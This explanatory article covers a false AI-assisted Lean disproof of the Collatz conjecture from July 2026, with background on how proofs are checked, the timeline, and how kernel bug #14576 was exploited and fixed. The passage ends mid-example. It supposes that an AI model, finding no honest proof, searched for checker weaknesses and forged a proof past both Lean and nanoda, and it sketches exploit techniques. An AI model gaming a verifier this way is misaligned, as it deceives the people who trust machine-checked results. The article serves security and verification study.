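# The false Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture and kernel bug #14576 (July and August 2026)

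## How Lean checks a proof

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean, a computer program that checks mathematical proofs, accepted it. The disproof was false. A week later, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a programming error in Lean's kernel, the part that makes the final decision on whether a proof is valid.

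### The Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a simple procedure on positive whole numbers. The procedure halves an even number, or triples an odd number and adds one, then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The mathematician Lothar Collatz introduced the idea in 1937, and the conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. The sequence from 27 takes 111 steps to reach 1 and climbs as high as 9,232.

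To disprove the conjecture, a proof must show that some starting number never reaches 1. Its sequence would either enter a loop that does not contain 1 or grow without limit. A computer could confirm a loop by following the sequence until a number repeated. Unlimited growth would need a mathematical proof, because the sequence could still fall after any number of computed steps. A disproof could also show that such a starting number exists without identifying it.

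Nobody has found a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture. Barina, in *Convergence verification of the Collatz problem*, reported on 7 November 2026 that every positive integer below 2075 × 2^60 (about 2.4 × 10^21) reaches 1, so any counterexample has at least 22 digits. The limit rises slowly. A 2025 journal article, *Improved verification limit for the convergence of the Collatz conjecture*, had already put it at 2^71, only about 1.3% lower.

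AI settled many old problems in 2026, and even the Riemann hypothesis was proved. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) dates the announcement of that proof to 20 November. The Collatz conjecture was still open at the start of December. *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026), a newspaper column of 26 November, presented it as easy to state and hard to prove. A partial result appears in a September 2026 manuscript by Lech Mazur on ProofAtlas, a website for mathematics by AI agents. It proves that a fixed positive fraction of starting numbers reach 1 in a number of steps no greater than 10.46 times the natural logarithm of the starting number. Lean has checked that proof too. According to the same page, the full conjecture remains open.

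### One small theorem, from source text to kernel

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check has so many steps that it is done by computer, with programs called proof assistants. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. De Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft, and a non-profit, the Lean FRO, has developed it since 2023. Its users have built a shared library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can cite.

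AI can now write formal proofs that are too long for people to read. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI agents wrote in 11 days, came to 13 million lines of Lean, by Hales's figures. People who believe such a proof do so mostly because Lean accepted it, so it matters what Lean checks before accepting a proof.

A very dull theorem is enough to show the process. Lean will prove that 17 plus 18 equals 35 and certify the result, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, by way of pointing out that correct and interesting are different things. A user could write it like this:

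```
theorem small_sum : 17 + 18 = 35 := by rfl
```

The part before `:=` names the theorem and states it. The part after is the proof, which here is the single instruction `rfl`. The name is short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. `rfl` is a tactic, a command that tries to build part of a proof automatically.

The elaborator handles this line first. It is the part of Lean that turns what a user writes into the detailed form the kernel checks, and most of its work consists of filling in what the user left out. The line does not say whether 17 is a natural number, a fraction or a real number; the elaborator settles on natural numbers. It looks up what the plus sign means for them. It then runs the tactic, which produces a proof term, the complete, explicit record of the proof. In abbreviated form the term is

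```
Eq.refl (17 + 18)
```

where `Eq.refl` is the rule that, for any `a`, gives a proof of `a = a`. The unabbreviated term is a good deal longer. The plus sign alone becomes a general addition operation together with the types of its two inputs and its output, and a reference to the definition of addition for natural numbers.

The kernel now receives the statement, `17 + 18 = 35`, and the proof term. It works out that the term proves `17 + 18 = 17 + 18`. This looks different from the statement, so the kernel computes 17 + 18, gets 35, and finds that the two agree. Lean then records the theorem. If the user had claimed 36, the tactic would have failed with an error message. If someone had bypassed the tactic and given the kernel the same term as a proof of `17 + 18 = 36`, the kernel would have computed 35, compared it with 36 and rejected the term.

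de Moura (2026), in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a lecture from May, uses a false proof that 3 is odd to make the same point. A number n is odd if there is a k with n = 2k + 1. The false proof offers k = 2, which would require 3 to equal 5, and Lean rejects it at once. (The right k is 1.) His moral was that users need not trust him or his automation: "You only need to trust the small kernel."

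### Statements as types

The kernel checks both proofs and ordinary programs by type checking, which most programmers already know. In many programming languages, every expression has a type, such as number or text, and the language rejects a program that tries to take the square root of a piece of text.

Lean extends this to mathematics by treating each statement as a type whose members are the proofs of that statement. For example, `17 + 18 = 35` is a type, and `Eq.refl (17 + 18)` is one of its members, just as 5 is a member of the type of natural numbers. A false statement is a type with no members. Lean checks a proof by checking that a given term belongs to a given type.

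Lean represents logical connectives as ways of building types. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that takes any proof of P and returns a proof of Q. A proof that something holds for every natural number is a function that takes a number and returns a proof for that number. A proof that there is a number with some property consists of a particular number and a proof that it has the property, so the false proof about 3 had to supply a value for k.

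Lean defines negation using the statement `False`, which is a type with no members. "Not P" means "if P then `False`". If `Collatz` stands for the statement that every positive number reaches 1, a disproof of Collatz is a term of type `Collatz → False`, which is a function that would turn any proof of the conjecture into a contradiction.

### Inductive types, parameters and projections

Most of the types in Lean are inductive types, which one defines by listing the ways to build their members. The natural numbers have two:

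```
inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
  | succ (n : Nat) : Nat
```

The type of natural numbers has two constructors, zero and successor. Successor takes a natural number and produces the next one. The number 3 is the successor of the successor of the successor of zero, and every natural number is built from these constructors. The kernel uses the list of constructors to derive a rule for proving things about all members of the type. For natural numbers, the rule is ordinary induction, by which a property holds for every number if it holds for zero and if, whenever it holds for a number, it also holds for the successor.

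An inductive type can have parameters, arguments that stay fixed throughout the definition. Lists are the standard example:

```
inductive List (α : Type) where
  | nil : List α
  | cons (head : α) (tail : List α) : List α
```

A list is either empty or an item followed by another list. The parameter α is the type of the items, so `List Nat` is the type of lists of numbers. `List 5` is invalid because 5 is a number and the definition requires a type. The kernel has to reject such errors wherever they occur, but in July 2026 it failed to check for them in one place, inside nested inductive types, such as a tree that holds a list of trees.

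A structure is an inductive type with a single constructor, which bundles several named fields together:

```
structure Point where
  x : Nat
  y : Nat
```

A projection takes one field out of a structure. For example, if `p` is the point with coordinates 3 and 4, the projection `p.x` is 3. Inside a proof term, a projection has three parts: the name of the structure type, the position of the field and the expression to take it from. A checker has to verify that these fit together. This check matters because fields can hold proofs as well as numbers. If a structure contains a number and a proof that the number is even, the second projection yields that proof. A checker that assigned the wrong type to a projection might accept a proof of one statement as a proof of another.

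The kernel also checks the definitions of types, because a bad definition can make `False` provable. Suppose Lean allowed a type `Bad` with one constructor, `mk`, which takes a function from `Bad` to `False`. One could then define a function `g` from `Bad` to `False` that takes a member of `Bad`, extracts the function inside it, and applies that function to the member itself. Then `mk g` would be a member of `Bad`, and applying `g` to it would prove `False` without any assumptions. The kernel therefore rejects any inductive type with a constructor that takes a function that has the type itself as an input.

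The trick is related to Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Bertrand Russell devised type theory partly to prevent such constructions from being written, and Lean uses a modern descendant of it, the calculus of inductive constructions. There is good reason to think this calculus is sound. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translates the usual set theory into the calculus, and a version of the calculus into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore also be a contradiction in the strengthened set theory. When Lean accepts a contradiction, the cause is much more likely to be a mistake in the program than a mistake in the theory.

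### Metaprograms and the untrusted elaborator

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and its developers wrote much of it in Lean. Users can extend it in the same language. A metaprogram is code that runs inside Lean and builds definitions or proofs. Tactics are metaprograms, and a mathematician who often repeats the same steps can write a tactic that produces them.

A metaprogram can also build a definition or proof term and send it directly to the kernel, bypassing the elaborator's checks. The July exploit depended on this. De Moura states in his postmortem that the elaborator catches the false proof's malformed argument when it is written as ordinary source text, so only a metaprogram could get it to the kernel.

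In the discussion that followed, some people proposed removing or restricting metaprogramming. De Moura called this misguided, since the elaborator is "untrusted by design". If a bug in the elaborator produces a faulty proof term, a correct kernel rejects it and the user sees an error message. The same holds if the faulty term comes from a careless student, an AI system or a program that strings symbols together at random, because the kernel checks only the term itself. The elaborator can therefore be large, sophisticated and constantly revised, while the code that everyone must trust stays comparatively small.

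De Moura seems clearly right that restricting metaprograms would not have stopped attackers from bypassing the elaborator. They could still write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory while Lean runs. The drawback of the design is that no later stage in Lean makes up for a check that the kernel omits.

The elaborator translates the statement of a theorem as well as its proof. Even a perfect kernel guarantees only that the term proves the translated statement, so a person still has to check that it is the statement they intended. For example, someone who redefined the plus sign could get Lean to accept `17 + 18 = 36` without exploiting a bug.

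### Gaps and axioms

People rarely write a long proof in order. Lean lets them put `sorry` wherever a proof or definition is missing and carry on with the rest. A small exercise in de Moura's lecture has `sorry` in place of the value of a number called `large`, and again in place of a proof that 37 is less than `large`. One solution replaces the first `sorry` with 38 and the second with a proof that 37 < 38.

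The kernel accepts a file containing `sorry`, which stands for an axiom that supplies a member of any type, but Lean prints a warning. A theorem that depends on `sorry` has not been fully proved, so people first ask whether a surprising Lean proof contains it. In July 2025, Sweeney (2025) asked the Lean community's chat forum, in *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, about a claimed proof of the conjecture "with no sorry". Michael Rothgang replied that a proof of only 140 lines felt impossible. Kumar's disproof a year later also had no `sorry`.

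An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The standard library uses three. One makes equivalent statements equal, one covers definitions that treat different objects as the same, and the last is a version of the axiom of choice, which ordinary mathematics uses freely. Users can add their own, so someone could declare the negation of the Collatz conjecture as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The command `#print axioms` exposes this by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems. The list would include the added axiom for the one-line proof, and the axiom behind `sorry` for an unfinished proof.

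The command works from terms that the kernel has already accepted. If the kernel accepts a bad term because of a programming error, there is no axiom to list.

### Why a contradiction proves everything

A proof of `False` is more useful to a cheat than a false proof of any particular theorem, because every statement follows from `False`. To see why, suppose both P and not-P hold. Since P holds, "P or 7 is even" also holds. But not-P holds too, so P is false, and the other half, "7 is even", must be true. The same argument works with any other statement in place of "7 is even".

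In Lean the same principle comes out of the rule for inductive types. To prove something about every member of a type, one deals with each constructor in turn. `False` has no constructors, so there are no cases to deal with, and the rule hands over a proof of whatever one asked for. Lean's name for this rule is `False.elim`. If an error in the kernel has allowed someone to obtain a term `bug` of type `False`, two more lines are enough:

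```
theorem collatz_holds : Collatz := False.elim bug
theorem collatz_fails : ¬ Collatz := False.elim bug
```

The symbol ¬ means "not". The kernel would accept both lines, and it would be following its rules correctly, since the only fault is in `bug`. The official release note, Lean (2026), describes the July error as one that let a malicious metaprogram obtain "a proof of False, or any other theorem". Kumar could therefore have used the same trick to prove the conjecture true. A disproof of this kind contains no starting number that fails to reach 1, nor any other information about the Collatz procedure.

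## The Collatz repository and the week that followed

Kumar published the disproof on 25 July as a repository, a public folder of source code, named CollatzLean. Kumar knew proof checkers well, having co-authored one called Candle. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes Candle as a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light, meaning that the checker itself has been mathematically proved to work correctly.

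The theorem in the repository was the negation of the conjecture, but Kumar did not name a number that fails to reach 1. That was not suspicious in itself, but it meant sceptics had no number on which they could immediately start running the procedure.

The claim that the Collatz conjecture had been disproved was not absurd on its face in the summer of 2026. Paulson, a creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, remarked that language models had become quite good at finding counterexamples to conjectures. He linked to an article about a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra.

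### What the disproof passed

The disproof passed the checks that a cautious reader would normally run first. It contained no `sorry`. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), an advisory sent to a public security mailing list on 2 August, reports that it also depended on no axioms. Most theorems in Mathlib depend on at least one of Lean's three standard axioms, so by this measure the disproof looked cleaner than most valid proofs. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did nanoda, the main separately written program for rechecking Lean proofs.

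Brossard, who used the same kernel bug to build a proof that 0 = 1, reported that a forged proof of this kind needs none of the cruder tricks for getting a false theorem into Lean. The tricks Brossard listed include using a metaprogram to turn off the kernel's type checking or to call a function that adds a theorem without checking it, and tampering with the compiled files that Lean loads. Someone auditing a suspicious proof would look for these early on. The forged proof is added in the ordinary way, and Lean accepts it even at its strictest level of checking.

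That made the bug more serious than one that Lean's developers had fixed three days before Kumar's repository appeared. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the release note for that fix, credits Patrick Hulin with finding the earlier bug with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier bug also let a malicious metaprogram prove `False`, but the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in more direct ways. The developers therefore concluded that the bug gave attackers no new capabilities. It did not affect Comparator, Lean's tool for checking that an untrusted proof establishes a given trusted statement.

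According to Lean's release note for version 4.32.2, an attacker could exploit Kumar's bug even against someone using Comparator, the recommended way to check a proof from an untrusted source.

### From the Collatz project to a one-hour fix

Nobody filed a bug report for three days. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan (kiranandcode on GitHub) reduced Kumar's project to a small proof of `False` and reported it to Lean's developers as issue #14576.

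The reduction to a short proof of `False` was a useful contribution. A surprising theorem about Collatz can have many explanations, most of them unrelated to the kernel. For example, the author may have defined the procedure incorrectly, so that the theorem is true but concerns some other sequence. A proof of `False` rules out this kind of mistake because `False` has no content to mistranslate, and Lean should never accept such a proof without a bad axiom. A short proof is also much easier for a developer to trace through the kernel step by step.

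De Moura writes in the postmortem that the Lean team pushed a fix one hour after the report. According to Brossard's timeline, de Moura submitted it. The fix made the kernel check some arguments that it had been skipping. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO reviewed the change and suggested improvements before the developers merged it. Lean 4.32.2 contains the fix, and its release note is dated 28 July, the same day as the bug report.

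The developers made the first fix in an hour, which is very fast for a change to the one part of Lean that everybody has to trust, and they soon returned to it. De Moura's postmortem announced a second change that would do more than check the types of the skipped arguments. It made the kernel reject a wider class of irregular definitions, and it reached users on 21 August in the release described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). The first fix had already stopped the known exploit, but the second change made it less likely that somebody would find a similar one.

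Brossard quotes de Moura as commenting that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are very good at exploiting soundness bugs in kernels.

News of the false disproof spread faster than the explanation. Paulson opened his post of 30 July with a mock announcement that Kumar had refuted the conjecture, then told readers that the proof was wrong. He had heard only a rumour, which was correct, that the cause was the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. Paulson has long criticised the design of systems like Lean, but he said he was not writing to gloat. He added that people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that somebody might find a monstrous new one the next day.

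By the time de Moura published the postmortem on 1 August, people were discussing the bug on the Lean community's chat forum and on X, LinkedIn and Mastodon. He insisted that the fault lay in the program and not in Lean's underlying theory.

### When users could get the fix

Brossard's advisory of 2 August, however, stated that no stable release contained the fix. It advised users to install a nightly build, an automatic daily snapshot of Lean's code, dated 29 July or later.

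This was almost certainly a mistake. Brossard treated 4.31.0 as the latest stable version at the time of the exploit, but Lean 4.32.1 had come out on 22 July. Having missed that release, Brossard could easily have missed 4.32.2 too. The date on the 4.32.2 release note may be the day the developers prepared the release, and users may have been able to download it only somewhat later. But de Moura wrote on 1 August, before Brossard's message, that new patch releases were out.

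A later entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), also gives 4.32.2 as the first version without the bug. However, it lists the bug as still present in 4.33.0-rc1, a release candidate (trial version) of the next main release, so a user could have had a version numbered higher than 4.32.2 that lacked the fix. The main release followed on 10 August, and its notes, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list the fix among several to the kernel.

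| Lean version | Date in 2026 | Contains the fix for #14576 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | 22 July | No |
| 4.32.2 | 28 July | Yes |
| Nightly build | 29 July | Yes |
| 4.33.0-rc1 | Before 10 August | No |
| 4.33.0 | 10 August | Yes |
| 4.33.1 | 21 August | Yes, with the second, stricter check |

Following Brossard's advice did no harm, since the nightly build contained the fix. But the advice may have led people who avoid nightly builds, as many organisations do, to think they had to wait.

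Lean's release note also urged anyone who checks potentially malicious proofs to install the newest nanoda, because upgrading Lean would not fix a separate bug in nanoda that Kumar's disproof had exploited.

### Who found the bug

The sources also disagree about who discovered the bug. Lean's release note states that Kumar discovered the issue and Gopinathan reported it. Brossard credits Gopinathan with the discovery and Kumar with the exploit. VulnCheck lists Gopinathan as the "finder" and puts Kumar and Brossard under "other".

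These three judgements are not independent. VulnCheck's description repeats, in nearly the same order, Brossard's list of the tricks that the forged proof avoids, so its credits may well come from the advisory too. The remaining disagreement is between Lean's developers and Brossard, who may mean different things by "discovery". The Collatz project already exploited the bug on 25 July, so whoever or whatever wrote that part of it came across the bug before Gopinathan did. Gopinathan was the first to identify it publicly as a bug in Lean's kernel. The release note's wording fits this sequence better, provided that Kumar understood what the project was doing.

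It is also possible that the AI model found the bug. De Moura describes the disproof as "produced with AI assistance", and the public record adds little to that. The postmortem, the release note and the two security notices do not identify the model, include its instructions, or specify which parts of the project Kumar wrote.

The best clue that the exploit was deliberate comes from nanoda. Jeremy Chen had reported a bug in that program, and its developers fixed it about a week before Gopinathan's report and a few days before Kumar's repository appeared. The disproof passed only a version of nanoda from before the fix. De Moura explains that the proof hid a bad expression where Lean's kernel never inspected it, and that the old nanoda accepted expressions of that kind. Two unrelated bugs in separate programs are very unlikely to line up like this by accident, so somebody, or some model, must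 have shaped the proof to get past both.

According to de Moura, Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Kumar's uncertainty suggests that the model did much of the work on the nanoda half of the exploit, because what the model had seen would hardly matter if Kumar had picked out that bug personally. It is weaker evidence about the model's role in the kernel half, since Kumar could have found the kernel bug first and then given it to the model.

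Breitner offered another explanation for the timing, that models strong enough to find such a bug had recently become available. If so, several people would be likely to find similar bugs independently within a few weeks of each other. Hulin's discovery, which led to the release of 22 July, fits this explanation, but one further case is weak evidence.

### What Kumar intended

Two accounts differ on how Kumar came to publish a false disproof. The Japanese news site Gigazine reported that Kumar came upon the contradiction while investigating the disproof. One party to a later bet about false Lean proofs wrote that Kumar had found the bug and used it playfully to help launch a company whose work relies on Candle.

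The careful construction of the exploit fits both accounts, and either could have produced exactly the same code. Kumar might have asked a model for a disproof of Collatz that Lean and nanoda would both accept. A capable model that found no honest proof might then have looked for weaknesses in the checkers, and Kumar might have learned only afterwards what it had done. Or Kumar might have asked for a kernel exploit from the start and chosen Collatz because it would attract attention.

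Kumar's company does not settle whether this was a stunt either. Its business is built on a verified checker, so a spectacular failure in Lean is good publicity. That gives Kumar a motive for a stunt, but someone who had found the bug by accident would have had just as much reason to publicise it.

Gopinathan, not Kumar, reported the bug. If Kumar already knew on 25 July that the kernel was at fault, Kumar published a working exploit three days before Lean's developers received a formal report. This would be unusual in computer security, where researchers commonly warn the developers privately first. In Kumar's defence, Brossard points out that the Lean project had no published security policy and had not turned on GitHub's system for private reports. The delay would also make sense if Kumar did not yet know what was wrong. Kumar's instructions to the model, and its replies, would be much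 better evidence than any of this.

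## The missing check in the kernel and how it led to a proof of False

Until the fix of 28 July 2026, Lean's kernel did not check the types of some arguments inside nested inductive types. A nested inductive type is one that appears inside another type in its own definition, and trees are the usual example.

### A tree that holds a list of trees

Suppose someone wants a type of trees in which a node can have any number of branches, each of them another tree. The shortest definition in Lean is this:

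```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

The only constructor, `node`, makes a tree from a list of trees. The list can be empty, so `node []` is a tree with no branches, and building it requires no existing trees. Larger trees can then be built from it, such as `node [node [], node []]`, which has two branches.

The kernel has more to check here than with the natural numbers. The constructor `succ` takes a natural number directly, whereas `node` takes a `List Tree`, and `List` is defined elsewhere in the library. Whether the definition is safe depends on how `List` uses its argument. A list only stores its items, so `List Tree` is harmless. If another type used its argument as the input of a function, nesting `Tree` inside it would recreate the type `Bad` from earlier, which makes `False` provable.

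The kernel also has to generate an induction rule for trees, which Lean calls a recursor. A tree's branches are stored in a list, so induction over trees requires proving something about lists of trees at the same time.

### How the kernel checks the tree

The kernel handles both problems by turning the nested definition into one without nesting. Breitner (2024), in *nested inductives in the kernel*, a forum thread he described as mostly an inner monologue, worked out the procedure from the kernel's source code. He had assumed that the elaborator did the conversion and that the kernel received only the result. In fact the kernel does it internally:

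1. It searches the constructors for an existing inductive type whose arguments contain the type being defined. Here it finds `List Tree`.
2. It generates an auxiliary type, a temporary copy of `List` with trees as its items, and puts this in place of `List Tree`.
3. It checks the new definitions by the ordinary rules and builds their recursors.
4. It changes the auxiliary type back to `List Tree` wherever it occurs in the types of the constructors and recursors, and records the result.

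After the second step the definition amounts to this:

```
mutual
inductive Tree where
  | node (branches : ListTree) : Tree
inductive ListTree where
  | nil : ListTree
  | cons (head : Tree) (tail : ListTree) : ListTree
end
```

The keyword `mutual` marks types that refer to each other, so Lean has to check them together. `ListTree` is the definition of `List` with `Tree` in place of the item type. Every occurrence of `Tree` is now explicit, so the kernel can check them all as it would check `Nat`.

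Users rarely see the auxiliary type, though it sometimes appears in an error message. *argument has type _nested* (Baskakov, 2024) describes an attempt to define a small programming language with records. One constructor took a list called `entries`, followed by a proof that the names in the list were all different. Lean rejected the definition because `entries` had the auxiliary type `_nested.List_1`. The kernel had already replaced the list with its temporary copy, and Baskakov's function for extracting the names worked only on real lists.

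### An argument that disappears

A comment in the kernel's source code, which Breitner quotes, gives the general rule for the second step. The kernel replaces

```
I Ds is    with    Iaux As is
```

Here `I` is the existing type, such as `List`, and `Ds` stands for the arguments supplied for its parameters. `Iaux` is the auxiliary type, and `As` stands for the parameters of the type being defined. (The `is` are indices, a kind of argument that may vary within a definition. They play no part in the bug.)

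`Ds` appears on the left of this rule but not on the right. This is harmless for `List` because its only parameter, the type of the items, appears in the constructor `cons`. When the kernel builds `ListTree`, it substitutes the argument `Tree` into `cons`, and the third step checks it there. The kernel would therefore reject a bad argument.

The trouble comes from phantom parameters. A phantom parameter is an argument of a type that none of the type's components mentions. A simple invented example is a box with a numerical label:

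```
structure Labelled (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
  item : α
```

A member of `Labelled Tree 7` contains one tree and nothing else. The 7 exists only in the type. This has honest uses, since a programmer might want to stop people from adding a length in metres to a length in feet even though both are just numbers inside. Now nest the box in a new kind of tree:

```
inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
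  | node : Labelled Tree 7 → Tree
```

The auxiliary type that replaces `Labelled Tree 7` has a single field, `item : Tree`, and doesn't include the 7. Replacing the number 7 with the text `"seven"` makes the definition invalid, because `Labelled` requires a number, but the auxiliary type is still the same. It therefore passes the third step's check, and the fourth step puts the invalid `Labelled Tree "seven"` back into the finished definition.

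The bug was that Lean's kernel examined only the auxiliary type. Lean's developers have put a test for it in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that runs many Lean proof checkers on a shared set of valid and invalid proofs. *Test "nested-unused-param"* gives the pattern as `L (E w) b`, where `E` is the type being defined, `w` is its parameter, `L` is an existing type that corresponds to `Labelled`, and `b` is the phantom argument, like the 7. The auxiliary type has a place for `E w` but none for `b`, so a checker that examines only the auxiliary type never examines `b`.

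People had been suspicious of this part of the kernel for some time. In *kernel extension*, posted two weeks after his first thread, Breitner (2024) suggested moving most of the conversion out of the kernel. Arthur Adjedj, who had been experimenting with this code, wanted to make the conversion more powerful instead. He argued that this need not make the kernel much less trustworthy, because all the important checks come after the conversion and would reject any malformed type it produced.

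That argument covers only one of the two ways a conversion can go wrong. In July 2026 the conversion turned a malformed definition into a well-formed one, so the later checks found no error.

By October 2024 Breitner was calling the complexity "a bit scary". He wrote that if he had to bet on where a programming oversight would cause a soundness bug, the handling of mutual inductive types would be high on his list. Adjedj agreed and added that it was easy to get lost in the details. Bug #14576 did turn out to be in that part of the kernel.

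This code was also fairly new. In *Lean4Lean*, a paper about a Lean checker written in Lean, Carneiro recalls that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. The Lean 4 developers extended the kernel, mainly to make it faster. Carneiro lists three of the additions: arithmetic on very large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in projections. Kumar's exploit used two of them. Carneiro also remarks that soundness bugs tend to survive where developers never tested because the error had not occurred to them. A badly typed phantom argument inside a nested type fits that description well, since no ordinary user would write one and the elaborator would reject it if they did.

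### From an unchecked argument to False

`Labelled Tree "seven"` is meaningless, but it is hard to see how anyone could use the wrong label to prove something false. Kumar's project used a more dangerous kind of bad argument, a projection for the wrong structure.

In the Arena's version, `b` is the expression `C.0 (C.0 w)`, where `C.0` is the projection that takes the first field of a structure `C` (Lean counts fields from zero). But `w` belongs to an unrelated structure, `W`, so even the inner projection is invalid.

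An invented pair of structures, simpler than anything in the real exploit, shows what can go wrong:

```
structure C : Type where
  impossible : False

structure W : Type where
  flag : Bool
```

Both definitions are legal. Nobody can build a member of `C`, because that would take a proof of `False`, so it is harmless for the first field of any `C` to count as a proof of `False`. But members of `W` are easy to build, since each one just contains `true` or `false` (the ordinary truth values used in programs, unrelated to the statement `False`).

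Suppose a checker accepts `C.0 w`, where `w` is the member of `W` that contains `true`. The checker gets the expression's type from the definition of `C`, so it concludes that the expression is a proof of `False`. But the expression's value comes from `w` and is `true`. The checker has assigned a value a type it does not have, an error programmers call type confusion, and here that immediately gives a contradiction.

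Kumar's project could not do it so directly. Whenever Lean's kernel type checks a projection, it compares the structure named in the projection with the type of the value, so it would have rejected `C.0 w` as a proof of anything. The bad projection had to go somewhere the kernel did not check, and the phantom argument was such a place. A phantom argument has no effect on what the members of a type contain, though, so at first sight putting the projection there seems rather useless.

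It became useful because the kernel checks each definition only once. The handbook *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel's environment as a map from names to declarations. Once the kernel accepts `E`, it adds the type to this environment, and later proofs can use it. The type of `E`'s constructor contains `b`, so when a later proof uses the constructor, the kernel treats `b` as already checked. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, one can then use `E` to build a proof of `False` that depends on no axioms. This proof is called `boom` in the test.

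From `boom`, the negation of the Collatz conjecture follows in one line, as any other statement would.

### The hash collision

The steps between the kernel accepting `E` and the finished proof of `False` are the most obscure part of the exploit, and they involve a hash collision.

A hash is a short number that a program computes from a longer expression. If two expressions have different hashes, they must be different, so the program can skip comparing them symbol by symbol. Programs also use hashes to look up results saved in a cache. But two different expressions can have the same hash, which is called a collision. Accidental collisions are rare, but an attacker can keep adding padding to an expression, without changing its meaning, until it has the desired hash. If hashes are 32 bits long, about 77,000 random expressions are enough for an even chance that two of them collide.

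The published accounts agree that the exploit used a deliberate hash collision. Brossard describes two padded boolean constants with the same hash, and writes that the kernel relied on hashes in a way that let the collision "bypass a type invariant". NVD's *CVE-2026-72844 Detail* (2026), the bug's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, adds that the two expressions also had the same approximate depth, meaning roughly the same number of layers, and says the effect "defeats kernel caching". The Arena describes the collision as disguising the malformed projection.

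These accounts are not enough to reconstruct what happened, because none of them identifies the cache, the invariant, or the point in the proof at which the kernel went wrong. "Defeats kernel caching" could mean that the kernel missed a saved result it should have used, or that it used a result belonging to a different expression. Brossard's wording suggests something closer to the second. If the two constants were `true` and `false`, and the kernel treated one as the other, a contradiction would follow easily, since Lean can prove that they differ. But Brossard does not say which constants they were.

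A different kernel bug, which Lean's developers fixed in August, is better documented. The Lean Language Reference explains that the kernel used to save its successful comparisons by merging equal expressions into groups. If it had found that A equals B and that B equals C, it would afterwards treat A and C as equal. That inference is valid in mathematics, but the kernel's comparison procedure sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal, so its answer for A and C could depend on which comparisons it had made earlier. One crafted definition exploited this to make the kernel build a faulty recursor, which made a proof of `False` possible. The exploit needed hash collisions, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records that even the vulnerable kernels rejected the definition once one of the hashes stopped colliding.

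Neither Brossard nor the NVD entry connects Kumar's project to the same weakness, although it was present in the kernel at the time. The developers fixed the August bug by replacing the cache, but for the July bug they added a type check and left the cache as it was. This supports the NVD entry's treatment of the collision as a technique for exploiting the flaw rather than the flaw itself, whereas Brossard discusses the collision under the heading of the root cause.

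### Was a projection check missing too?

The accounts also differ on what the flaw was. Lean's developers describe one missing check, on the arguments for phantom parameters. The NVD entry, whose text comes from VulnCheck, lists two defects. The first is that Lean's kernel does not verify that the structure named in a projection matches the value's type, and the second is the gap in the handling of nested types. VulnCheck's title for the entry mentions only the projections, and Brossard's explanation also centres on them. The Lean Kernel Arena, by contrast, calls the projection "merely the payload", meaning the harmful part that got in through the gap.

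The developers are almost certainly right, and the best evidence is that their fix worked. The fix makes the kernel type check the argument `b`. A kernel that couldn't detect a mismatched projection would have checked `b` and accepted it, but the repaired kernel rejects the test. VulnCheck itself gives 4.32.2 as the first safe version, and Lean's release note for that version describes only this repair. So the kernel must already have had a working check for projections, which it failed to apply to `b`.

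The claim about projections has two possible sources. One is nanoda, which did lack this check until shortly before Kumar's project appeared. The other is a smaller weakness in Lean. The Lean Language Reference lists a change in version 4.33.0 that makes the kernel compare structure names when it decides whether two projections are equal. It classes the change as hardening rather than a soundness fix, which seems fair, because two well-typed projections that take the same field from the same value must name the same structure anyway. The omission could matter only if a badly typed projection had already got past the kernel.

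The disagreement matters to people who write proof checkers. Someone who relied on VulnCheck's title might add only a check for mismatched projections, leaving phantom arguments open to every other kind of badly typed expression. The mistake is easy to make in a new checker. In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena listed results for 36 checkers, including two versions of Lean's own kernel. The false proof was rejected by 31 of them, four gave no verdict, and one, metalean-fast, still accepted it.

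### The fix and the case it did not cover

The developers made the first repair in pull request #14577, a proposed change to the project's code. The kernel now type checks the whole nested expression `L (E w) b`, including any phantom arguments. In the invented example, it rejects the definition because `"seven"` is text and `Labelled` requires a number.

In the comments on the pull request, Adjedj pointed out a related case that this would not catch. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* preserves it. The type `E` again has a parameter `w` from the structure `W`, and its constructor has this type:

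```
E.mk : (w : W) → L (E ⟨false⟩) → E w
```

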